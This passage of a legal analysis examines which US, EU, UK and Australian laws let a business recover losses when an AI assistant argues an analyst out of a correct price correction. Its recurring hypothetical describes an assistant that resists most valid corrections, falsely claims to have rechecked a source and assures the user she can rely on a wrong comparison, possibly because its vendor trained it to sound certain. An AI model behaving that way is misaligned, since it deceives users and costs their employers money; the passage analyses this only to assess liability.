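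An injury is harder to avoid when the user can't see the records the assistant relies on. Suppose the assistant takes its prices from a purchasing database that the analyst can't open, and she remembers from a phone call that supplier B charges $46. She could call the supplier again, but she has far less reason to do so once the assistant has told her that it checked the record. Sayyed similarly argues that the existence of competing AI services doesn't make an injury avoidable if the practice is undisclosed and hard to detect. An employer can't choose an assistant that handles corrections better if no vendor publishes figures on how its assistant handles them.

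The third condition, benefits, protects assistants that are right to disagree. Model A in the earlier example usually gave way only when the user was right, so its firmness did users far more good than harm. Model B resisted most right corrections as well as most wrong ones. Its vendor could hardly defend that resistance as necessary for accuracy, especially if making the assistant quote the disputed line would fix much of the problem at little expense.

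The FTC also mentions undue influence, but it applies the idea only to "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. Its examples include sellers who offered fraudulent cures to cancer patients and salesmen who dismantled home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. A chat window that anyone can close is far less coercive. According to an FTC speech on the history of unfairness, the agency overused the concept in the 1970s, provoked Congress, and then almost entirely avoided it in the 1990s. Given that history, the agency is unlikely to apply an ambitious theory of coercion to a dispute over machined parts.

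### What the dark-pattern cases were about

The FTC has used both tests, along with a 2010 statute on online subscriptions, against dark patterns. The sums in these cases are large, and vendors' lawyers know the cases well.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games (2022) | Confusing buttons in the game Fortnite charged players at a single press, and children could buy without a parent's involvement | $245 million |
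| Vonage (2022) | Customers could sign up for phone service online but had to get past an agent on the phone to cancel | $100 million |
| Match (2025) | A misleading guarantee, a difficult cancellation process, and lockouts for customers who disputed charges | $14 million |
| Chegg (2025) | A hard-to-find cancellation process, and charges that continued after customers had cancelled | $7.5 million |
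| Amazon (2025) | Screens that enrolled people in Prime without their knowledge, and a cancellation process designed to stop them leaving | $2.5 billion |
| Instacart (2025) | Misleading "free delivery" offers, and free trials that became paid memberships without proper disclosure | $60 million |

Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC consists of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC says Amazon's own documents helped the agency's case. In one, someone described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". According to Ho's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*, Amazon says the settlement only requires it to keep the sign-up and cancellation process it had already adopted.

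The $520 million often given as Epic's bill combines two cases. The FTC obtained $245 million over unwanted purchases. The other $275 million was a penalty for violating children's privacy rules, according to an earlier FTC announcement.

In all six cases the disputed decision was whether to buy, consent to a charge or cancel, not whether an answer was right. Epic and Match come slightly closer because both companies locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges, but this punished customers for objecting rather than persuading them that they were mistaken. Vonage comes closest because it put customers who had already decided to leave through to a "retention agent" whose job was to change their minds. If a vendor gave its assistant that job, the FTC would already be familiar with the practice.

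Even for subscriptions, the law on persuading customers who have asked to cancel is unsettled. A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's broader rule on subscriptions in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. In March 2026 the agency started again with a request for public comment, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). Among other things, the agency asks whether a company acts unfairly or deceptively when it responds to a cancellation request with discounts instead of promptly honouring it.

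The subscription statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, applies to online offers that treat a customer's silence as agreement to pay, such as automatic renewals. Sellers must disclose the terms, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The statute also lets the FTC seek civil penalties and refunds. The FTC has a harder time obtaining money under Section 5 alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that its power to seek injunctions does not let it obtain refunds. The subscription statute could apply to the vendor's charges for the assistant, but not to what the assistant tells the analyst about supplier B.

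### When a business counts as a consumer

The FTC's 1964 test for unfairness expressly included injury to "competitors or other businessmen". The current test refers only to consumers, but the FTC has continued to protect small businesses. A federal court in Illinois accepted this in 2008, when it rejected IFC Credit's argument that small businesses and non-profits were not consumers. IFC Credit, a finance company, was collecting payments on telecoms equipment leases they had signed.

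The FTC has brought several such cases since:

- In 2022 the payment processor First American agreed to pay $4.9 million over surprise exit fees and withdrawals from the accounts of small merchants.
- In 2024 the FTC settled with Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners. The settlement gave certain schools the option of cancelling their contracts.
- In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI to entrepreneurs and small businesses as a replacement for human sales staff. The FTC alleged that some buyers had lost as much as $250,000.

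The FTC's case against the business credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet, finalised in 2022, is the closest to a dispute over a correction. The FTC alleged that businesses had no clear and reliable way to fix errors in their credit reports, while the company sold them products it said would improve those reports. The FTC can therefore treat the handling of business customers' corrections as a consumer-protection matter. But these businesses knew that the information Dun & Bradstreet was selling about them was wrong and had no reliable way to get it changed, whereas the analyst had stopped believing that a correction was needed.

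A manufacturer with 120 employees would probably be small enough for Section 5 to protect. Section 5 sets no maximum size, so it does not automatically exclude a multinational, but the well-known cases involve small firms, schools and charities. Size also counts against a company under the deception and unfairness tests, because a large buyer has specialists, lawyers and approval procedures that make it harder to mislead and make its losses easier to avoid.

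The FTC doesn't have to show that the person deceived is also the one who lost money. In the office-supply frauds it has pursued for decades, a caller misleads whichever employee answers the phone, and the employer pays the bill. The FTC could therefore treat the analyst as the person misled and the manufacturer as the injured customer, a combination that causes serious problems under EU law. It would be less concerned with the analyst's own harm, because it says that emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and a reprimand from her boss is a matter for employment law.

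### The FTC's position on AI accuracy

Most of the FTC's AI cases concern companies' claims about their products, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that it was only 53% accurate on general text, and in August 2025 finalized an order that requires evidence for such claims. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and accepted an order in January 2025.

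The manufacturer's most practical argument rests on these cases, because they concern the decision to buy the assistant. "Like an expert in your pocket" is probably puffery, which the FTC does not pursue because ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. But the vendor of model B would have great difficulty justifying the claim "Corrects itself when you spot a mistake", because the model kept its answer after 35 of 50 valid corrections.

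In December 2025, however, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate detailed fake reviews. It concluded that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The complaint was based on what customers might do with the tool rather than on false claims by Rytr, so the decision does not affect the Workado approach.

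The FTC's newest theory extends beyond advertising to how companies design their models. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, told the FTC to set out how Section 5 would override state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs" of AI models (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement on 1 July after a 2–0 vote and took comments until the end of that month. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) as a proposal.

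According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC reasons that consumers reasonably expect the most accurate output the technology allows, because AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems. A company that steers outputs towards another objective without disclosing it is probably deceiving consumers, whatever its reasons. The FTC's main examples are ideological, such as training a model to distort facts to make up for historical injustices. The FTC also argues that a state law can push a company into such deception, and names Colorado's AI Act, which the state has since revised. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) adds that a company can avoid liability by disclosing its other objectives repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously.

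On its face, the proposal does not help the analyst. It distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology. Nobody designed the assistant to favour supplier B, so the misread price counts as a hallucination.

The assistant may have defended the price because the vendor trained it to sound certain when challenged. Suppose the vendor's records show that it did this because customers who receive confident answers renew their subscriptions. The assistant would then be putting an undisclosed objective, customer retention, ahead of accuracy. The FTC's examples don't include this case, but its reasoning covers it because motive is irrelevant. Sayyed argues that the principle has to apply to every undisclosed objective or to none, which would make a commercial objective as deceptive as an ideological one. Only the vendor's own records could prove a commercial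 motive.

Sayyed also wants the FTC to confine the theory to statements that someone can verify, such as a claim that a system consulted a particular source, and not to treat the persuasiveness of advice as true or false. This limit would suit the present case fairly well, because the theory could then cover an assistant that falsely says it has rechecked the quotation but not one that merely argues well for a bad supplier.

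More broadly, he objects that the FTC presumes what consumers expect instead of proving it. Its main evidence is a report that consumers accept AI outputs unchecked more than 90% of the time. He thinks this may show that people rely on AI, but not what they expect of its training. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) goes further and asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the First Amendment does not allow a government agency to decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposal's vague wording would let officials informally pressure developers. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objects that complying with a state consumer-protection law is not deceptive, and that breaking one is more likely to be.

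A policy statement is not binding, so the FTC cannot use one to displace state law. Courts would decide for themselves whether a state law conflicts with Section 5. A state law requiring assistants to reread a source when a user disputes a figure would make their outputs more accurate, so it seems unlikely to conflict with what the FTC proposes.

### State laws that protect individuals

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans some AI manipulation, but its ban is far narrower than the EU's. It forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage someone to commit physical self-harm, harm another person or engage in criminal activity. Recommending the wrong supplier is none of these. The manufacturer's loss could arguably be described as harm to "another person", because Texas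 statutes generally use "person" to include companies, but nobody aimed to have the analyst harm her employer.

The Texas Act's intent requirement would exclude almost every case of an assistant that argues too much. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, has to show what the developer or deployer intended. Under the EU's ban, by contrast, an effect on behaviour can be enough.

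The Act defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting only in an individual or household context, and expressly excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. This definition affects provisions that use the word "consumer", such as the one that requires the attorney general to set up an online complaint form. It does not by itself exclude the analyst from the manipulation ban, which protects any "person".

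California's law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, excludes workplace tools even more plainly. It mainly addresses bots that form relationships with their users, and it exempts bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity or internal research.

Californian privacy law is more promising because it covers employees, whereas most states' privacy statutes exclude people acting in a commercial or employment context. The California Consumer Privacy Act protects all California residents, and since 2023 it has applied fully to employees' personal information. It defines a dark pattern as a user interface designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Under the state's regulations, the company's intent is only one factor, so an interface can be a dark pattern even if nobody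 meant it to be, particularly if the company knows of the effect and does nothing about it.

That definition closely fits an assistant that wears its users down, but the Act uses it narrowly. Consent that a company obtains through a dark pattern is invalid, and companies may not use dark patterns when they take privacy requests. In 2025 California's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website required more steps to refuse advertising cookies than to accept them. That complaint, like the FTC's cases, concerned consent.

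This law could protect an employee's correction in one situation, because California residents have a right to have inaccurate personal information corrected. Suppose an employee tells the company's HR assistant that it recorded her start date as 2021 when she joined in 2019. If the company takes such requests through the assistant, and the assistant argues until she gives up, she can claim that the company used a dark pattern to obstruct a legal right. She would still have to persuade the regulator that the conversation is part of the interface, and the employer must be large enough for the Act to apply. The analyst could not make the same argument, because the price of a machined part is not personal information.

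### State laws that companies can use

General state laws against unfair and deceptive practices offer the manufacturer more recourse than any of the AI statutes. They often let the victim sue, and several extend that right to companies.

Under Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act of 1973, for example, a company counts as a consumer unless it has assets of $25 million or more, or belongs to a group that does. A manufacturer with 120 employees might well fall below that line, so it may be a consumer under this act even though the state's AI law does not treat it as one. It would still have to show that it bought the assistant, that the vendor did something on the statute's list, such as claiming qualities the product lacked, and that it suffered a loss because it relied on this.

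In Massachusetts, section 11 of chapter 93A lets one business sue another for an unfair or deceptive practice that costs it money, if the conduct occurred primarily and substantially within the state. The court can double or triple the damages if the violation was knowing or wilful. A vendor that had seen results like model B's and kept promising reliable comparisons could face those higher damages. The court would consider that the buyer was a business and could have checked the vendor's claims.

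Under California's Unfair Competition Law, any person or company that has lost money through an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice can sue. But a private claimant can recover only what the defendant took. The $50,000 went to supplier B, so the manufacturer could expect at most to get some of its subscription fees back from the vendor. California courts have also been reluctant to let sophisticated companies use this law for disputes over their own contracts.

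A February 2026 change to New York law lets the state's attorney general act against unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, including those directed at businesses. One form of abuse is taking unreasonable advantage of someone's reasonable reliance on another to act in her interests. An employee who relies on an assistant that the vendor describes as working for her at least comes close to fitting that description, though the vendor would say it took no advantage of her because it gained nothing from the order. Private claimants can't use the new provisions and can still sue only over deceptive practices that affect consumers at large.

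All of these laws give the analyst little recourse, because she didn't buy the assistant and hasn't lost any money. The manufacturer may also have claims in contract or for misrepresentation, which don't depend on who counts as a consumer.

### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

Several US states sued OpenAI in 2026, mainly alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

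The suits test whether general consumer-protection law can hold a company responsible for how its chatbot behaves over many conversations, and how far the company's public assurances about safety bind it. If the states win on the second point, a manufacturer could make a similar argument against a vendor that advertised reliable answers despite having evidence to the contrary.

These cases do not test whether an assistant may argue a user out of a right correction. The alleged victims are members of the public, many of them young, and the harms are physical and psychological. An assistant that encourages a delusion also agrees with a user who is wrong, which is nearly the opposite of the fault in the analyst's assistant. A court order that made chatbots contradict their users more often would help people with delusions, but it could leave an employee with a valid correction worse off unless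 it also required the chatbot to check who was right.

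## When the customer is a business

The manufacturer lost the €50,000, so it has more reason to sue than anyone else. The FTC has often treated small firms as consumers, but EU consumer law excludes every company, and a company's losses may not count under the AI Act's ban. Its remaining options are a few statutes on dealings between businesses and ordinary contract and negligence law.

Before the sale, the vendor told the manufacturer what the assistant could do. Months later, the assistant told the analyst that she could rely on its comparison. The law covers the vendor's sales claims much better than the assistant's assurance, even though the assurance led to the order.

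### Statutes that protect business buyers

*Directive 2006/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) sets the EU's minimum protection for traders against misleading advertising. It defines advertising as any representation made in the course of business "in order to promote the supply of goods or services", which includes a claim on the vendor's website that the assistant "corrects itself when you spot a mistake". As in EU consumer law, a court or authority can stop a misleading claim without proof of loss or fault, and can require the vendor to produce evidence for the claim.

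The assistant's replies to the analyst fit the directive's definition of advertising poorly. The firm had already bought the assistant, and nobody was paying the vendor to promote supplier B. A reply that urged her to upgrade to a more expensive plan would be advertising, but a reply that defends a wrong unit price normally isn't. The directive also has no rule on aggressive practices, so it doesn't address pressure, and it doesn't require member states to give the misled company damages. Member states may protect traders further against misleading advertising, and several have also legislated on aggressive practices.

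Section 4a of Germany's *Act against Unfair Competition* (2010) bans aggressive practices against consumers and "other market participants", which includes anyone who supplies or demands goods or services, so the manufacturer qualifies. The definition of undue influence is nearly the same as in EU consumer law, so the manufacturer would still have to show that the vendor exploited a position of power to apply pressure. Section 5, on misleading practices, is easier to satisfy because it covers false statements about a price advantage.

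The German act covers more of what happens while a product is in use than the directive does. It applies to conduct during and after a transaction, including conduct directly connected with performing a contract, and the vendor performs its contract by answering the analyst's questions. It also covers conduct that benefits a third party's business, such as supplier B's. However, German courts have generally left poor performance to contract law, and a court may well treat a misread quotation as merely poor performance.

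Even if the manufacturer won on all these points, it would get no money under the act, because only competitors and consumers can claim damages and it is neither. Competitors, listed trade associations, consumer bodies and chambers of industry and commerce can seek an order to stop the practice, so the manufacturer could ask its chamber to act. Supplier A may be better placed to claim damages, because it competes with the business that the false comparison benefited. It would have to show that the vendor was at least negligent, and it would normally have only six months to claim.

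**Belgium.** The *Proposition de loi modifiant le Code de droit économique* (Chambre des représentants de Belgique, 2019), as adopted by parliament, bans both misleading and aggressive practices between companies. CMS's *New Belgian rules against abuse of economic dependence* describes the definitions as modelled on those for consumers. They differ from the consumer definitions in two useful ways. First, a company's "transactional decision" expressly includes deciding to continue a contract, so a false assurance that keeps the manufacturer subscribed could count. Second, when judging pressure, a court must consider one company's contractual position towards the other, as well as how persistent the practice is.

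Corporate INTL's *Unfair Market Practices Between Companies* gives a multinational's abuse of its dominant position as an example of undue influence. That might describe a large software company that threatens to cut off a small customer during a billing dispute, but not an assistant that argues with a user through three rounds of tables about machined parts. The rules on misleading practices are again the better choice. A Belgian company can itself go to court to stop the practice and claim damages under the general law of fault.

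The same Belgian law bans the abuse of economic dependence. SPF Economie's *Fini la loi du plus fort*, a guide from the Belgian economy ministry, explains that a company is dependent if it has no reasonable alternative and its partner can impose terms that normal competition would not allow. A manufacturer whose purchasing records are all stored in one vendor's software might be dependent on that vendor. But the abuse must also affect competition on the Belgian market, and the guide's examples, such as arbitrary price rises and cut-off supplies, are not much like an assistant arguing about a price.

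Italy's Consumer Code extends its rules on unfair commercial practices, including aggressive ones, to microenterprises. These are businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The manufacturer is too big to qualify. The freelance translator, whom the EU directive leaves out, would be protected in Italy, but only if the assistant's replies affect a decision about a product. The same condition applies to consumers.

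France's rules on misleading practices cover those aimed at businesses of any size. Firms with up to five employees also get some consumer rights, including a right to withdraw, when they sign a contract away from the seller's premises for something outside their main activity. These rights cover a plumber who buys software from a visiting salesman but not one who signs up online, and they don't govern how the software behaves afterwards.

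The United Kingdom's Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 implemented the EU's advertising directive and stayed in force after Brexit. They use much the same definition of advertising, so they have the same gap for replies an assistant gives while a business is using it. Public authorities enforce them, and a breach doesn't in itself entitle the misled company to damages.

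**Australia.** Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law is the broadest of these provisions. It bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, not only in advertising, whoever the victim is. A company that loses money as a result can sue for damages. In the *Trivago* case, the Federal Court found that a hotel-comparison site had misled users through algorithmic rankings, and in 2022 it ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million. The victims were consumers and the rankings favoured booking sites that paid Trivago more, so the vendor in the manufacturer's case would have a stronger defence. But after *Trivago*, a company would struggle to argue that output isn't its own conduct just because software composed it.

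Section 21 bans unconscionable conduct in supplying goods or services, and it protects companies as well as individuals. Courts may consider undue influence, pressure and unfair tactics, and may look at a "system of conduct or pattern of behaviour" without identifying a particular victim. This suits software better than a rule about what one salesman said to one customer. The standard for unconscionable conduct is high, though, and an unforeseen fault would probably not meet it. A vendor would face a much greater risk of liability if it knew its assistant argued users out of valid corrections and left it unchanged because customers kept renewing.

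| Law | Vendor's sales claims | Assistant's replies in use | Can the manufacturer claim damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU advertising directive | Covered | Normally not covered | The directive doesn't require it |
| Germany | Covered | Arguable | Not under this act |
| Belgium | Covered | Arguable, mainly for decisions about the vendor's own product | Yes |
| Italy | Covered for microenterprises | As for consumers | No, it is too large |
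| France | Covered if misleading | As for consumers | Yes, under general civil liability |
| UK marketing regulations | Covered | Normally not covered | No |
| Australia, section 18 | Covered | Probably covered | Yes |

### Undue influence in contract law

"Undue influence" has an older meaning in the common law, as a ground for setting aside a gift or contract. This doctrine usually doesn't fit an assistant that wears people down, though it sounds as if it should, and the leading cases show why.

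In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave her property to the mother superior. The sisterhood's rules discouraged her from seeking outside advice. The English Court of Appeal considered that the superior's position raised a presumption of undue influence, but the woman lost because she waited about six years after leaving to sue. Lord Justice Lindley wrote of protecting people from being "forced, tricked or misled" into parting with their property.

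*Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, a 2001 House of Lords decision, concerned wives who had mortgaged their homes to support their husbands' businesses. If a claimant shows that she placed trust and confidence in someone, and that the resulting transaction calls for an explanation, the court infers that the person abused her trust unless the other side produces evidence to rebut the inference.

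The Californian case *Odorizzi v Bloomfield School District* (1966) is about pressure more than trust. Police had arrested a teacher and questioned him, and he had gone about 40 hours without sleep. The school's superintendent and principal came to his flat and urged him to resign at once or face publicity. The court held that he could try to undo the resignation. It listed seven signs of excessive persuasion:

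- an unusual time
- an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
- heavy emphasis on the consequences of delay
- several persuaders against one person
- no independent adviser
- a claim that there is no time to consult one

The analyst's exchange shows almost none of these. She was at her desk in working hours, nobody hurried her, and she could have asked a colleague. Trust is a more plausible basis, because some employees come to depend on an assistant for judgements they once made themselves. But a court would have to extend a doctrine about relationships between people to a relationship with a product, and it would ask why a €460,000 order with an ordinary supplier called for an explanation.

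The bigger difficulty is that undue influence is a ground for undoing a transaction, and the analyst made no transaction with the vendor. The manufacturer did have a contract with the vendor, but signed it long before the dispute. Cancelling that contract would return some subscription fees, but supplier B would still have the €50,000.

The manufacturer could instead cancel the order with B because of the software's influence only if B knew of that influence or had enough warning to ask about it. This is the rule in *Etridge*, where husbands had influenced their wives and banks held the mortgages. Supplier B received an order from a company and did not know that software had argued for it.

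The doctrine fits better when the disputed decision concerns the vendor's own contract. If the assistant persuaded the firm's office manager to renew for three years instead of cancelling, there would be a transaction to set aside, and the vendor would have benefited from its own product's influence.

### Misrepresentation and negligence

Misrepresentation law deals with false statements that lead someone into a contract. If English law applies, the manufacturer's claim about the vendor's sales material is fairly strong. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the vendor must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said. A vendor would struggle to show reasonable grounds for "corrects itself when you spot a mistake" if it had seen its assistant resist 35 of 50 valid corrections, as model B did in the earlier example, or if it had never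 tested whether the statement was true.

The manufacturer would still have to connect that claim to the €50,000. It could argue that it let employees use the assistant to compare quotations because the vendor had promised that corrections would work. That is believable if the manufacturer asked about corrections before buying, and less so if nobody there read that page of the website.

Section 2(1) applies when one party to a contract misleads the other into making it. It doesn't cover the assistant's own assurance, "You can rely on this comparison", because that led the manufacturer into a contract with supplier B, not with the vendor.

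English law deals with statements like that through negligent misstatement, which goes back to *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for one of its clients. The House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility", and AI vendors may use similar disclaimers.

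In *Chatbots duty of care*, Wong writes that no English court has decided whether a chatbot's provider owes such a duty, but thinks existing Supreme Court cases suggest that it does. Wong expects the extent of the duty to depend on what the provider said its product could do. If it marketed an "intelligent assistant", the standard might be that of a human secretary. Once a colleague had shown a secretary the line with the €46, the secretary would be expected to use it in the next table.

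The fullest guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in final form in summer 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led group, and its statement concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce concludes that contract and negligence can handle most AI cases without new legislation. In *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya notes that the statement isn't binding but expects courts to consider it.

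A vendor isn't vicariously liable for its assistant in the way an employer is for many of its employees' wrongs. The taskforce's reason is that an AI tool is not a legal person and so can't commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the vendor itself was careless. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce would look at decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than at the output alone. That helps the manufacturer, which objects less to the assistant misreading a price than to the vendor releasing it without checking how it handles valid corrections.

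The model provider is harder to hold liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* summarises the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. But losses of this kind are foreseeable if the provider's own tests show that its model defends wrong figures against valid corrections. Even then, the provider may have no direct dealings with the manufacturer on which to base a duty.

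### Whether the assistant's assurance is the vendor's statement

People usually cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) for the idea that a company is responsible for what its chatbot says. When Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death, the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy page contradicted this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650. It also saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the website against another.

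The manufacturer can rely on Moffatt v. Air Canada only in part. A Canadian small-claims decision is not binding in Europe, and Wong observes that the tribunal found a duty of care without discussing earlier authority. The facts also differ. Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline about its own fares, while the manufacturer's assistant was in effect working for the manufacturer on a question about someone else's prices. Moffatt believed the chatbot from the start, whereas the analyst had already found the right figure.

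As Slaughter and May describe the taskforce's approach, a chatbot's statement can be attributed to a company if the company either held the chatbot out as speaking on its behalf or represented that the chatbot's statements are true. The first condition fits a customer-service bot much better than an assistant inside a spreadsheet. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* confirms that an implied representation of accuracy may be enough for the second. A vendor that sells its product as a reliable way to check supplier prices comes close to making one. A company that merely passes on output labelled as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably takes on no responsibility for its accuracy.

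The assistant's statement "you can rely on this comparison" can't supply the missing representation, because the assistant's own words can't show that the vendor endorses them. Similarly, under English law, a human agent generally can't create his own authority just by claiming to have it. The manufacturer needs something from the vendor, such as an advertisement, a sales email or the vendor's standing instructions to the assistant. If those instructions include "reassure users who doubt a result", the assurance is much closer to being the vendor's own.

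Instructions of that kind might even raise the question of deceit, which requires a false statement made knowingly or recklessly. Young, in *When chatbots mislead*, points out that misrepresentation law traditionally depends on human intention and agency. Here the relevant human would be whoever wrote the instruction knowing how often the assistant was wrong, though evidence of this will be rare.

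### How far the manufacturer is to blame

A court that found the vendor liable could still reduce the damages because the manufacturer contributed to its own loss. Freshfields expects such reductions particularly in a commercial context. Mishcon de Reya relates the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it leads through serious and avoidable hazards.

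The vendor would say that the analyst is in the same position as that driver, because she knew about the €46. But unlike the driver, she no longer believed in the danger when she went ahead. The manufacturer's case is weaker on its own procedures, because it let one person's conversation with software decide a €460,000 purchase.

The reduction can be large. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), accountants gave a building society negligent advice on accounting for certain investments, and the Supreme Court left in place a 50% reduction for the society's own imprudence. A similar reduction here would leave the manufacturer with €25,000.

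Some business users also face claims from their own clients. Suppose an accountancy firm prepares the comparison for a client, and the assistant argues the firm's trainee out of the €46. The client can sue the firm for failing to use reasonable skill and care. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks professionals could be negligent if they fail to validate AI output, and an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. The firm then has to recover what it can from the vendor under the vendor's terms.

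### Warranties and standard terms

A warranty is a contractual promise about a product or service, and the buyer can recover damages for a breach without proving carelessness. The manufacturer would benefit greatly from a warranty that the assistant will reread the source document when a user disputes a figure, but vendors don't include one in their standard contracts. They may promise that the service will broadly match its documentation, which seldom guarantees right answers. English law also implies a term that a business will provide its services with reasonable care and skill, unless the contract validly excludes it.

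In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for business customers followed the usual pattern of making the customer responsible for evaluating outputs, disclaiming any warranty of accuracy, and generally capping liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's terms also stated that customers should not rely on factual assertions without checking them independently, and required customers to tell their users the same. A vendor that builds an assistant on one of these models will usually pass similar terms on to its own customers, since it can't recover more from the model provider than the cap allows.

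If the manufacturer pays €30 a month for each of 40 users, its annual fees are €14,400. Even if it won on every other point, it would still bear at least €35,600 of the loss because of the cap. Many contracts also exclude "indirect or consequential" loss. The overpayment is arguably a direct loss if the vendor sold the assistant for comparing prices, but the vendor would dispute that.

The manufacturer complied with the duty to verify. The analyst checked the output, found the mistake and reported it three times. Her check failed because the product argued her out of her finding. A clause that makes the customer responsible for checking is reasonable when the product does not interfere with the check, and a court could fairly read the clause as assuming that it won't. This argument would be new, and the vendor would answer that verification includes acting on what the check finds.

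### When courts refuse to enforce a cap

Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier that deals on its own standard terms can rely on a term limiting its liability only if that term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Courts consider the parties' bargaining strength, what the customer knew, and whether the supplier could have insured against the loss.

Courts have both rejected and upheld caps on a software supplier's liability. In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL*, faulty software overstated the number of people liable for a local tax, and the council set the tax too low. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000, but the trial judge put the loss at about £1.3 million. The courts found the cap unreasonable because the council had no leverage against a company of ICL's size, few competitors could meet the council's needs, and ICL had insurance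 cover of £50 million. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the buyer claimed about £5.5 million over a failed computer system. The Court of Appeal upheld terms that limited the supplier's liability to the price, roughly £104,600, because two experienced companies of similar strength had negotiated the deal.

The manufacturer's bargaining power is closer to the council's in St Albans, since it clicked to accept terms it could not change. In other ways its case is closer to Watford, because there are many competing assistants and the clause on checking outputs was easy to see. Its loss is also only about three and a half times the cap, whereas the council's was thirteen times. An English court might well uphold the cap. The 1977 act's main controls also don't apply if English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it, so they would not protect a Belgian manufacturer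 that accepted an English-law clause.

Other countries, such as Germany, go further. German courts review standard terms even between businesses, and a supplier can't use them to escape liability for gross negligence. For ordinary negligence in an essential duty, it usually can't limit its liability below the losses that are typical and foreseeable for that kind of contract. An overpayment is a typical and foreseeable result of a bad price comparison, so a court could strike down a fixed cap of €14,400.

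The Belgian law voids terms that create a manifest imbalance between companies. It presumes that a term is unfair if it frees a company from liability for gross fault or for failing to perform the contract's essential obligations, unless the company proves otherwise. A vendor would reply that its essential obligation is to provide access to an assistant, not to provide correct answers. The law also exempts terms that define the main subject of the contract from this review if they are clearly worded. Much would therefore depend on how the contract describes the product, since a vendor promises much less by selling "access to a text-generation service" than by selling "automated supplier comparison".

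US courts mostly enforce liability caps between businesses unless there is fraud, wilful misconduct or unconscionability. In all of these countries, a vendor that lied about its test results would find it very hard to limit its liability with a cap.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and unlike its predecessor it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. However, only natural persons can claim compensation under it, so a company can't use it to recover its own losses from a defective assistant.

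It covers almost nothing that the manufacturer lost. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes don't count. Purely financial loss doesn't count either, so the manufacturer's claim would fail even if companies could bring one.

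A few losses at work qualify. If an assistant persuaded a self-employed courier that her correct tyre pressure was wrong and her van crashed as a result, she could claim for her injuries, and for the van if she also used it privately. An analyst whose dispute with an assistant caused a diagnosed psychological illness could in theory claim, but she would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect made her ill.

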